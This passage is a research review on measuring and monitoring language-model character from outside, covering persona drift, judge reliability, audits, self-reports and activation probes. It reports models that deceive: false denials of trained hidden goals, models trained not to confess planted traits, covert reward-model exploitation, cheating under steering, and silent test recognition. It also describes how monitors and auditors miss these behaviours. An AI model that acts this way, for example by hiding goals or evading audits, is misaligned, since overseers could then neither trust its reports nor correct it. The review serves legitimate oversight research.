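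Many users wouldn't mind an assistant with a favourite programming language, so the judge's scores are weak evidence about harm. A fixed-rule test comes closer to measuring a practical problem. Models were told to reply with a single command, without an introduction or formatting. The four Claude models in the comparison did so less often after real sessions than after filler, by 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points. The drop was smallest for Opus 4.1, in which the judge had found no drift, so the rule and the judge evidently measure different things.

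Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to their usual character in coding conversations of up to 15 turns. Ding and colleagues present their much longer sessions as an extension of that work, but they found the opposite. Length can't fully explain the difference, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step and Sonnet 4.6 reached the same figure by step 25. The two studies also measured different things, and steering Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis did not restore the judge's scores.

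Coding tools periodically replace the older part of a long conversation with a summary. This did little to reset the models, since the gap changed by an average of only −0.03 across 169 such replacements. But a short corrective message brought nearly all of them back to their usual manner.

Two features of the design make the gaps hard to interpret. In the main comparison, every model continued a conversation that Claude had written, so the results for GPT or Gemini may partly reflect imitation of Claude. How far these models drift in their own sessions is unknown. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the baseline, and in one check it was 0.20 relative to filler but 0.68 relative to an empty conversation. Text from an unrelated real session had almost the same effect as the model's actual history, which suggests that realistic working material in general causes the shift.

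### How far can judges be trusted?

Ding and colleagues then extended the test to all 57 sessions, mainly using Claude Sonnet 5 as the model under study. With their usual judge, Sonnet 4.6, the average gap was +0.17. When judges from five model families scored the answers, their averages ranged from −0.12 to +0.17, so whether the sessions appeared to make the model more or less like its usual self depended on the judge. The five-judge consensus was +0.04. The consensus of the Sonnet and GPT judges was +0.025, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.010 to +0.060, which is indistinguishable from zero.

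Subtracting a baseline removes judge error that is the same for every answer, but not error that depends on what the answer says. If a judge marks every answer 0.3 too low, both averages fall by 0.3 and the gap stays the same. But if one judge penalises every stated opinion and another forgives opinions that come with a reason, they will agree on the cautious answers given after filler and disagree on the opinionated answers given after the real session, so they will report different gaps.

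The judges agreed more on the ranking of models than on the size of the gaps. Every judge family placed Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In September 2026, the researchers added three newer models, testing each on ten sessions with Sonnet 4.6 as the only judge. The gap was +1.20 for Claude Opus 5, +0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1, and +0.01 for GPT-6. Opus 5's gap is several times the spread between judges in the larger study, so its direction is probably right even if its exact size isn't. Fable 5.1's gap is no larger than the one on which the five judges disagreed.

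Some apparent disagreement between judges comes from small samples. In an early check with five answers per condition, Sonnet 4.6 gave Haiku 4.5 a gap of +0.80 and GPT-5 gave it −0.20. With 125 answers per condition, they gave +0.90 and +0.82. Judges can also agree on a gap that a larger sample reverses. Both first gave DeepSeek V3 a gap of −1.00, partly because its host had returned some empty answers, but with a larger sample they gave +0.44 and +0.54.

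Judges can also share a bias, which comparing them with each other won't reveal. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 151 people and three judge models rate answers from 25 models on five traits. Across models, the two sets of ratings correlated moderately (0.51 on average), though people often disagreed with one another about single answers too. The judges' ratings of how wordy a model was followed its actual word count much more closely (0.87) than people's ratings did (0.44). A model that gives long but useful answers could therefore get a worse verdict from all three judges than from its readers. The most direct way to find such a bias is to have people rate part of the sample.

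### Audits in which one model questions another

A fixed list of questions can miss behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates the search for those circumstances. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes how an auditor model invents a scenario for the model under test, called the target, and a judge model assesses the result. The auditor plays the user and also writes the replies of any tools the target tries to use, such as a file system. All of this works through an ordinary API.

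Each audit starts from a seed instruction that specifies what to look for, for example whether the target will encourage a user who is about to make a bad investment. Petri 2.0 comes with 181 of these, according to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026). The auditor can normally go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. This makes it good at finding bad behaviour but makes it harder to estimate how common that behaviour is. Bloom, a related tool, is meant for such estimates. It generates many scenarios for one chosen behaviour and measures how often that behaviour occurs.

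The result depends heavily on the auditor. *ANCHOR* (2026) compares Petri with a new auditor that gives tasks to coding agents that take real actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0 for harm and risk under Petri and 82.1 under the new auditor. Giving Petri the new auditor's tasks and a stronger auditor model made no difference, and Haiku still refused 82.6 per cent of the time. The new auditor was specially trained for this work, and its own developers ran the comparison, so the figures don't settle which tool better measures Haiku's behaviour in ordinary use. They do mean that a low score may reflect a weak auditor. *Audit tools of the trade* adds that results can change with the background material the auditor receives.

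The target model may also recognise that a scenario is simulated. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview found that a model can do this without mentioning it, and may behave better as a result. An outsider who sees only the text would miss such cases. Good behaviour in an audit is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, and an outsider cannot reliably tell how much weaker. Bad behaviour is stronger evidence, though a model might also behave worse than it would in a real situation if it takes a far-fetched scenario for fiction.

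More realistic tests should reduce the problem. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* tries to make tests more realistic by letting the auditor compute for longer and by using the software that surrounds a model in real deployments. Ding and colleagues used real sessions, but they introduced each question with a request to set the coding task aside, which a model could well take for a test. Without that request, Sonnet 4.5's gap late in the main session was 1.18, about the same as with it. The request therefore didn't cause the drift, although the model may have recognised the question as a test either way.

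### Personality questionnaires

The easiest way to measure a model's character is to ask the model to describe itself. Many researchers have given language models human personality questionnaires, especially those for the Big Five, a standard set of broad traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. A model tends to give similar answers each time, which makes the results look trustworthy.

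Questionnaires designed for humans might measure the wrong things in language models, so Contreras wrote 300 items about habits that vary between models, such as unnecessary refusals and disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers were very consistent and sorted into five traits: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Contreras then compared these self-descriptions with people's ratings of the models' actual answers.

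The average correlation between models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings of them was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the differences between models. For guardedness (caution and readiness to refuse), it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be due to chance.

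On responsiveness, the self-descriptions agreed better with the judge models (0.53) than with people (0.18). Someone who checked the questionnaire only against the judge models would have concluded that it worked. Contreras treats the gap between judges and people as suggestive, because it rests on one statistical test that barely reached significance.

Broad traits predict specific actions poorly even in humans, where correlations rarely exceed 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore compared how well a model's behaviour was predicted by Big Five items and by questions about the task it was about to do. Before a card game, for example, they asked the model whether it intended to turn over cards carefully. They tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. In the first three tasks, the specific questions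 correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average when the questions and the task were in the same conversation. The best Big Five traits reached no more than 0.07.

When the questionnaire and the behavioral test were in separate conversations, the correlation between them fell from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty and from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. The models described their sycophancy in similar terms both times but behaved differently when the questionnaire was still in the conversation, so answering questions about sycophancy had changed how sycophantic they were. Ding and colleagues avoided this kind of interference by asking their questions on a copy.

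*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models' self-reports with their behaviour in scenarios written to match each statement closely, and again found that the self-reports predicted behaviour poorly. Some mismatches are reasonable. For example, a model may say it encourages people to consider the other side's view, yet advise against doing so when that view is harmful. But a customer who needs to predict the model's behaviour still learns little from its self-description.

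### Has the model changed?

A measurement of character applies to the model that gave the answers, and a provider can replace or alter that model without telling anyone, or even by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, degraded up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

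One kind of test compares two collections of answers to determine whether a single model could plausibly have produced both. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) formalized this as a statistical test, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to unofficial resellers of closed models. At one reseller, answers sold as coming from GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed detectably from those of the official models on mathematics and science questions. A reseller that passes may still be serving a different model, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

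*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper test for APIs that return log probabilities. The test sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. These values fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages over many requests. If one token's average moves from −0.5 to −0.7 and another's from −1.2 to −1.1, the mean shift is (0.2 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.15. To find out whether chance could explain this, the researchers pool the old and new readings, split them at random many times, and count how often the shift between the two groups is at least 0.15.

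The researchers checked 189 model endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None occurred at the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran itself, although GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service appeared to change once. The researchers contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes and none confirmed any, so some could be false alarms. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test on whole answers. But only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned log probabilities.

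The later method needs only the tokens. It looks for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. If both have a score of 4.000 and the temperature is at its minimum, the model sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights might raise one score to 4.001, and the model would then pick that token nearly every time. The tester finds such prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues tried this on 131 endpoints and found suitable prompts for most of them, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only tests.

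Like the fingerprint that Finlayson and colleagues proposed, these methods detect a change without showing whether it affects character. New hardware or an edited system prompt can also trigger them, so the tester's next step is to ask the model the character questions again.

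## Can anything an outsider sees stand in for the activations?

Users of a closed model can't project its activations onto a persona vector, but they can see their own messages, the transcript, token probabilities from some APIs, and the model's statements about itself. A signal from these sources could stand in for the projection only if the two rose and fell together. Researchers can check this on open-weight models, where they can measure both, but few have done so for character traits.

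### The user's messages

Lu and colleagues made one such check while studying what moves a model along the Assistant Axis. They took about 15,000 user messages from their simulated conversations and used a small separate model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the projection of the answer that followed:

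predicted projection = w · e + b

Here e is the embedding of the message, and w and b are fitted parameters. The formula explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the projections (R²), depending on the model, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how much the projection changed from the previous answer.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. If so, a change of subject should bring a drifting model most of the way back. They add that the latest message depends on the conversation so far, which makes the two influences hard to separate.

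The low figure for changes also limits what such a monitor could detect. Suppose a model's projections over four turns are 9, 11, 9 and 11 in a coding conversation, and 1, 3, 1 and 3 in a therapy-like one. Someone who knows only the topics can predict 10 for every turn of the first and 2 for every turn of the second. These predictions account for 94 per cent of the variation, but none of the changes between turns. The real conversations came from four areas, two of which had much lower projections than the others, so part of the high R² may come from telling the areas apart.

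A company that runs a chatbot on a closed model could still use these results. Low projections tended to follow messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, asked what its experience was like, requested a particular literary voice or disclosed emotional distress. The company could check conversations with such messages more closely. High projections followed technical questions, editing requests and tasks with clear limits.

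The forecast depends only on what users wrote, so it is the same whichever model answers and however it answers. Lu and colleagues showed the relationship only in Gemma, Qwen and Llama. Fitting the formula to a closed model would require projections of its activations, which an outsider can't see. The outsider would have to borrow a formula from one of those three models and assume that the closed model reacts to messages in the same way.

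### Prompts compared with example sentences

Nautilus Compass, which Wang released in May 2026, also works from the user's prompts. It is meant for people who use closed coding assistants. Wang uses "persona drift" to mean things like forgetting the user's rules or claiming agreements that never happened.

The tool relies on short example sentences called anchors. A positive anchor describes a good working habit, such as searching the project's notes to see whether a problem has come up before. A negative anchor describes a bad one, such as storing a secret key in a file because the project is small. For each prompt q, the tool finds the three positive anchors and the three negative anchors closest to it and calculates

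score⁺(q) = Σ wₐ cos(e(q), e(a)) / Σ wₐ, over the three positive anchors

score⁻(q) = the same, over the three negative anchors

drift(q) = score⁺(q) − score⁻(q)

where e(q) and e(a) are the embeddings of the prompt and the anchor, cos is their cosine similarity, and wₐ is the anchor's weight, normally 1. Suppose the similarities are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46 for the positive anchors, and 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51 for the negative ones. The drift score is 0.48 − 0.52 = −0.04. The tool raises an alert below −0.032, so it would add a warning, with the matching anchors, to the text the model receives.

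Wang tested the tool on 100 invented prompts, half of them good and half bad, and measured its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen bad prompt as more worrying than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The first anchors, maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", did no better than guessing (0.51). Rewriting them as first-person descriptions of tasks raised the AUC to 0.79, and a better embedding model raised it to 0.84. It reached 0.92 after Wang added ten negative anchors based on prompts that the tool had misclassified in the same test. Wang acknowledges that 0.92 therefore doesn't estimate how well the tool would do on new prompts.

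The paper's abstract also reports an AUC of 0.83 on prompts from real Claude Code sessions, labelled by a Gemini model. The section describing this test contains no results, only a note that they will follow, so the paper gives little support for the 0.83 so far. The code is free, but Wang works at a technology company and describes the tool as the first product on a wider platform, which is a reason to want independent tests.

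Even a perfect result on these tests would not measure the model itself, because the labels describe prompts and the tool computes its score before the model answers. A careless request triggers an alert even if the model would have refused it, and the tool gives no alert when a model begins to flatter someone who asks ordinary questions.

Wang tested whether the alerts improve behaviour. Six models, none of them Claude, answered 20 bad prompts with and without the alert, and a seventh model scored the answers from 0 to 1 on four kinds of good conduct. The average across all four rose from 0.83 to 0.84, well within chance. Resistance to inventing past agreements rose from 0.80 to 0.87, which is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. But with four independent measures, chance alone would produce at least one such result about 19 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19). Refusal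 of destructive commands fell slightly on average and by 0.145 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because the alert spells out the command.

### A second model as the reader

An outsider who has a closed model's transcript can feed it to an open-weight model, as though the open model had written the answers, and project the open model's activations onto its own persona vectors. This is possible today with a modest computer, but the resulting numbers are hard to interpret.

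When a second model reads a closed model's answer, the second model's activations depend only on that text and its own weights. If two closed models give the same answer for different reasons, the second model therefore produces the same projection for both. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation, the model cheated while reasoning in a composed tone. A second model would have had only the composed reasoning and the code to work from.

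In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model Olmo-3-7B read 1,652 pieces of advice written by people, which a language model had sorted into five styles. They measured Olmo's activations along seven trait directions. Advice that comforted people while bypassing their own judgement scored 0.38 standard deviations above average on sycophancy, and cynical advice scored 0.75 above average on impoliteness. These results are sensible, so the projections capture something about the writing. But they can't be measurements of the writers' own activations, because the writers were human and have no residual stream. Kumar and colleagues stress that they measured a model reading advice that someone else had supplied.

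They also measured the advice against 275 role directions, and some results were odd. Constructive, supportive advice was closest to roles such as "hybrid" and "ecosystem". When another model sorted the same advice, the trait results stayed much the same, but the closest roles for the warmer styles mostly changed.

A model's activations also differ between reading text and writing it. According to *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), models trained as assistants have an internal signal that marks text placed in their turn as not their own. Normal ranges based on a reader's own answers may therefore be wrong for another model's text.

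When the model that wrote a text rereads it, the new activations seem to work almost as well as the originals. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to detect whether outside pressure had changed a model's answer. In one task, the model judged whether someone in an anecdote was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at a preferred verdict. In the other, an agent decided whether to accept a code change while a planted instruction told it to accept. Some monitors used the original activations, and others used activations from a replay with the wording, layout or system prompt altered. The original activations always gave the best results, but they beat the best replay by at most 0.014 AUC.

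This helps people who use open-weight models, since they can replay a saved conversation. With a closed model, a different model has to read the text, and the evidence that this works comes mostly from research on factual errors. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes on five open-weight models to detect invented names, dates and citations, then had each model read the others' answers. The AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of what a probe achieved on its own model's text.

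An invented citation is false whoever writes it, so a reader that knows the subject can catch it without knowing anything about the writer. The probes did worse on text from larger models, and Obeso and colleagues suggest that the smaller readers lacked the knowledge to check it. A small reader might have similar trouble with subtle flattery by a frontier model. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) removes unhelpful steps from a model's reasoning to make factual errors easier to detect. When Qwen3-32B read the output of two smaller models, it recovered most of the benefit of using those models' own internals. However, it needed their full reasoning, and one of the two was another Qwen model.

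Some evidence suggests that related models organise character in similar ways. When Lu and colleagues had the pretrained version of Gemma 2 27B read text written by the assistant version, the main directions of variation among roles were nearly identical in the two versions. This supports using one version of a model to read another, but it is much weaker evidence for using Gemma to read Claude.

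In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave eleven open and closed models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families yes-or-no questions about short passages, and recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer. They then removed one sentence at a time to measure how much each sentence affected the answer. The open and closed models agreed fairly well on the answers, with a median r² of 0.67 (the share of variation in one that the other accounts for). They agreed less on which sentences mattered, with a median r² of 0.40.

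For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, the r² was 0.66 over all the questions, but 0.42 or 0.35 when Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions with the same correct answer. The first figure therefore partly reflects how often both models were right. Two models can give the same answers but differ in how confident they are and what they base those answers on.

The open models' attention, meaning how much weight they gave to each sentence while reading, was almost useless for predicting which sentences mattered to a closed model, with an r² that never exceeded 0.03. It did hardly better at predicting this for other open models, so the choice of measurement explains the failure at least as much as the switch between models does. *Sightline* (2026) uses a similar method, tracing how information flows through a closed model's calls by measuring an open model's attention as it reads the recorded text.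 Given this result, such tools have to be checked against the closed model's behaviour, and *Sightline* includes a check of this kind.

None of these studies tests whether a reader model's projection on a trait such as sycophancy matches the writer model's. A simple experiment with two open-weight models could test this. One model would write the answers, and researchers would measure both models' activations on the same text. They would then compare the projections within each topic, so that differences between topics didn't inflate the agreement. Until someone does this, a second model's projection is best treated as another judge's rating of the text.

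### Token probabilities

Where an API returns token probabilities, an outsider gets a small but genuine reading of the closed model's own activations. Chlenski and colleagues use the difference between the log probabilities of two possible tokens:

log P(yes) − log P(no) = h · (u_yes − u_no)

Here h is the final activation, and u_yes and u_no are the rows for "yes" and "no" in W, the table that turns activations into scores. In the earlier toy model, let the first token be "yes", with row (1, 0), and the second be "no", with row (0, 1). For h = (2, −1), the scores are 2 and −1, and their difference is 3. The projection of h onto u_yes − u_no = (1, −1) is also 2 + 1 = 3. The outsider can calculate this projection without knowing h or W.

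Apart from a scaling factor, this is a projection like a persona-vector reading, but two words fix the direction, and it belongs to the last layer. It shows how strongly the model leans towards saying "yes". When the model is asked whether it has been flattering the user, the number is a more finely graded version of its own answer, so a model inclined to deny flattery will lean towards "no". Chlenski and colleagues also had to leave out Claude and GPT-5 because their APIs returned no log probabilities.

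For some narrow questions, the scores a model gives its possible answers work almost as well as its activations. In experiments by Oldfield and colleagues, the model had to answer with one of two tokens. The difference between the two tokens' scores detected whether outside pressure had changed the answer with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for monitors trained on the original activations. This is probably because, when the suggested answer scores only slightly higher, the model would often have chosen the other one without the suggestion. The score difference did less well in cases where rewording the question changed the model's behaviour.

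Longer answers have no single pair of tokens to compare. Obeso and colleagues tried to detect invented details from the model's uncertainty about each token. On short trivia questions with Llama 3.1 8B, this worked slightly better than a linear probe (0.94 against 0.92), but on long answers by Llama 3.3 70B it did much worse (0.71 against 0.87). In a long answer, a token can be uncertain because several phrasings would work, and this looks the same as uncertainty about a fact. A monitor for sycophancy in long answers would probably have the same problem, since praise can be worded in many ways.

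### Batteries of follow-up questions

One way around this is to ask the model short-answer questions after it finishes responding. QueRE, the method in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025), uses a series of these questions. Some are about the response ("Would you change your answer?"), while others, such as whether the model can understand emotions, have no obvious connection to it.

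The unrelated questions make sense if we think of the replies as measurements. Suppose a model says "yes" to three follow-up questions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7. A researcher can treat (0.9, 0.2, 0.7) much like a short list of activations and train a small classifier on many such lists. The replies don't have to be true, as long as they differ, on average, between the cases the researcher wants to tell apart.

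QueRE predicts how well a model performs. To use the same idea for sycophancy, an outsider would need a large set of answers labelled as sycophantic or not, and would have to show that a classifier trained on them works on new topics. If the API returns no probabilities, the outsider must estimate them by asking each question repeatedly. With 20 repetitions, the margin of error on a probability near 0.5 is about 22 percentage points, and with 100 it is about 10. Asking 30 questions 100 times each takes 3,000 requests to assess a single answer, which is too many for routine monitoring.

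*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses a related technique on agents that may have read planted instructions. It adds a question with options A and B to the agent's context, presents the options in both orders, and compares their probabilities. In seven of the eight open-weight models, the two options took up most of the probability, so the question produced a clear choice, though not necessarily a correct one.

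### Self-reports and visible reasoning

A model's own account of itself is the easiest signal to collect, but personality questionnaires predict behaviour poorly, and self-reports are least useful when a model is hiding something. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested eight models that had each been given a hidden goal through training. When asked, the models could falsely deny that goal, and they could also honestly deny goals they didn't have. An outsider would see only a denial in both cases, but for five of the eight models, probes on the activations distinguished the false denials from the honest ones with an AUC between 0.90 and 0.997.

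A model may describe itself wrongly without lying, because it has no accurate picture of its own habits. Asking such a model to be honest wouldn't help. For one model, trained to underperform at mathematics, the probe scored only 0.63, and further tests suggested that the model didn't necessarily believe it had the goal in that context. The score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour.

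Visible reasoning can be more informative, because the model writes it while working on the task. Oldfield and colleagues note that monitors that read this reasoning catch some kinds of bad behaviour reasonably well in current models. They also call this approach fragile, since later models may write reasoning that is harder to understand or less faithful to what produced the answer, or may write none.

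Customers of closed models often get only a summary of the reasoning, which can omit important details. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a single remark in the full reasoning revealed the model's deception about its margin of error. A customer with a one-paragraph summary might have read only that the model had estimated a margin of error.

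## How much does a monitor lose without activations?

How much an outsider loses by seeing only a model's text depends on whether the text contains the evidence. A judge can spot open flattery in the text, so activations can at best make it cheaper or quicker to find. But if a model would give the same answer whether it was honest or lying, nobody can tell which from the answer alone.

Researchers have several times compared monitors that use a model's activations with monitors that don't, but mostly on related tasks such as spotting risky conversations, lies and hidden goals. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that scores the same answers for sycophancy with both a persona-vector projection and a judge.

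### Risky conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, using examples written by GPT-4o. They compared these probes with Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 70 billion weights that read the same conversations as text. They tested both kinds of monitor on six datasets, including medical notes, mental-health conversations and attempts to provoke harmful replies.

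The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91, about the same as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion weights. The largest text monitors did better. With thresholds that allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones and the best text monitor caught 55 per cent. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would raise 43 correct alarms and the text monitor 55, each alongside 99 false ones, so alarms from either would need a further check before anyone acted on them.

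The probe used about a million times less computation. It multiplies each token's activation by two learned lists of 8,192 numbers, which takes about 16,000 multiplications per token, while a text monitor with 12 billion weights needs about 12 billion. The saving depends on already having the activations, as the company running the model does.

Combining the two usually worked better than using either alone with the same amount of computation. The probe scored every conversation, and a text monitor then read only those on which the probe was least certain. The exception was the text monitor that used the most computation, which the combination roughly matched with a fraction of the computation. Even adding a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, which did worse than the probe, improved the result, so the two probably make different mistakes. The probe mistakenly flagged a question about collecting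 a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped when the researchers deleted "emergency".

GPT-4o assigned the correct labels by reading the conversations, so the text contained all the information needed to assign them. A test like this can show that monitoring activations takes less compute than reading the text, but not that activations reveal anything a good reader would miss. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states show up only in activations.

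### The same words, true or false

*Telling FIBS* tests cases that a reader can't settle from the text alone, including the false and honest denials of hidden goals described earlier. A monitor that saw only the denials would have to give identical denials the same score, so it could do no better than guessing.

Another of its experiments used exam questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers planted an answer key that pointed to a different option. If the model switched without mentioning the key, they counted its new answer as one that it believed to be false. In all but the smallest Qwen model, the best probe detected these answers almost perfectly.

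But a much simpler signal often worked as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the log probabilities of "yes" and "no". For the eight models with hidden goals, this gave a median AUC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. On the exam questions, the two methods did about equally well in the larger Qwen models, and the probe did better in some of the smaller models.

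Suppose an honest model says "yes" with a probability of 0.999 and a lying one with a probability of 0.97. Their replies would look the same nearly every time, but the probabilities would differ. If an API returns log probabilities, a customer may therefore be able to recover much of what the probe detects. Without them, the customer would have to ask the lying model about 33 times, on average, to get one "no". A model trained to lie with complete confidence might defeat this method, and *Telling FIBS* doesn't test such a model.

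A well-chosen judge can also make up for missing activations. Models developed in China sometimes repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions, and the probes detected such answers with an AUC of at least 0.98 in every model but the smallest. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the answers by reading them, so a text judge can catch them too, unless it shares the bias.

The researchers trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of honest answers, the probe flagged 94 per cent of the denials to business customers but only 2 per cent of the denials to free users. *Telling FIBS* suggests that the model's character with free users may not "believe" it has the goal. An activation monitor, like a judge, may therefore miss a character that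 isn't active in the conversation.

The best probes narrowly beat the best text monitors at detecting sabotage by agents (an AUC of 0.987 against 0.977 in one set of tests), but the text monitors didn't see the agents' reasoning. *Telling FIBS* describes earlier comparisons as mixed, and cites Parrack and colleagues (2025) among the studies in which probes did at least as well as text monitors. But *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a common type of deception probe often flags harmless fiction and role-play. A character monitor would have to handle a lot of both.

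### Searching for planted traits

Unlike a monitor, which scores the conversations it receives, an auditor can choose what to ask. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on models with planted behaviours, several of which are character traits. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, excessive deference to users or encouraging emotional attachment. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, for a total of 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

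An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Reads or changes activations? | Successful runs (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5 |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | No | 58.0 |
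| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | No | 53.2 |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with the same help | No | 51.6 |
| Transcripts from Petri | No | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3 |

The five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent in models where the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession. In models trained on example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. Sparse autoencoders helped little in any group.

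The agent reliably found flattery and emotional bonding through ordinary chat alone, because the models showed both in everyday answers. Deference to users was harder to find, and the agent identified it in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 41 of 64 with Petri's transcripts. For these traits, a better search of the model's behaviour seems to help more than examining its internals.

A customer of a closed model may not be able to reach 58 per cent, because the three best tools control the exact text that the model receives or continues, including the markers that show whose turn it is. Chat APIs usually add these markers automatically, so the customer may be limited to a result closer to the one in the first row.

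The low scores for activation tools don't prove that the activations lacked the information, either. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often failed to help the agent even when they had produced useful evidence in separate tests. The agent sometimes used the tools too little, couldn't pick out the important results or failed to draw the right conclusion from them. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools.

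### The auditing game

Marks and colleagues (2025) created the target of Anthropic's auditing game, the Claude Haiku 3.5 model described earlier that secretly exploits scoring errors. It had learned of 52 such errors from documents based on an invented Oxford study. To win, an auditor has to find the motive behind the model's odd habits by showing that the model knows it is exploiting documented errors.

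In earlier automated versions of the game, auditors needed training data to win. Sparse autoencoders helped only when they had been trained on the same documents as the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the successful ones may have been a complicated way of searching the data.

In the 2026 repeat, the auditors were agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports that agents without access to training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time when they could read natural language autoencoder descriptions, and less than 3 per cent of the time when they could not, even with other interpretability tools.

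This is good evidence that activations can reveal a motive that is very hard to find through conversation, although most attempts still failed. If each audit had an independent 12 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten audits would succeed about 72 per cent of the time (1 − 0.88¹⁰). With a 3 per cent chance, that figure would be 26 per cent. Somebody would still have to identify the correct report among the ten.

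Training data could be more useful than activations. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often searched for something like "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately, and the autoencoder didn't improve their results. Agents with the data from every stage of training did worse, because they mostly searched the later stages. For this model, an outsider with the right documents but no activations would have been in a strong position.

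### What activation readings inherit from text

Persona vectors depend on text judges because researchers use the judges' scores to choose which answers to average and, usually, which layer to use. How a judge's errors affect the vector depends on the kind of error.

Random labelling errors do little harm. In the earlier politeness example, the polite mean was (2, 2) and the rude mean was (2, 0), a difference of (0, 2). If the judge swapped 10 per cent of the labels at random, the means would become (2, 1.8) and (2, 0.2), a difference of (0, 1.6). The vector would be shorter but point the same way, so it could be more reliable on a single answer than the judge that helped build it. If the judge consistently mistook warmth for sycophancy, however, the sycophancy vector would point partly towards warmth, and a test scored by the same judge wouldn't reveal the problem.

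A direction can also track something that accompanies the trait. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that its sycophancy probes may partly detect agreement. Suppose one user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, another says that it is Sydney, and the model agrees with both. Only the second agreement could be sycophantic, but a probe that had learned to detect agreement would score both highly. It would still look accurate in a test that compared sycophantic answers with disagreements. The paper proposes testing the probes on sycophantic and genuine agreements, but didn't do so. A judge that can identify the capital of Australia would easily tell the two agreements apart.

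Ding and colleagues tested whether restoring a model's position on the Assistant Axis would also restore its behaviour. Qwen 3 32B had a lower projection after a long coding session than in a fresh conversation. The researchers measured the gap at layer 32 and added it back along the axis at every token:

h ← h + α(p_fresh − p_drifted)v

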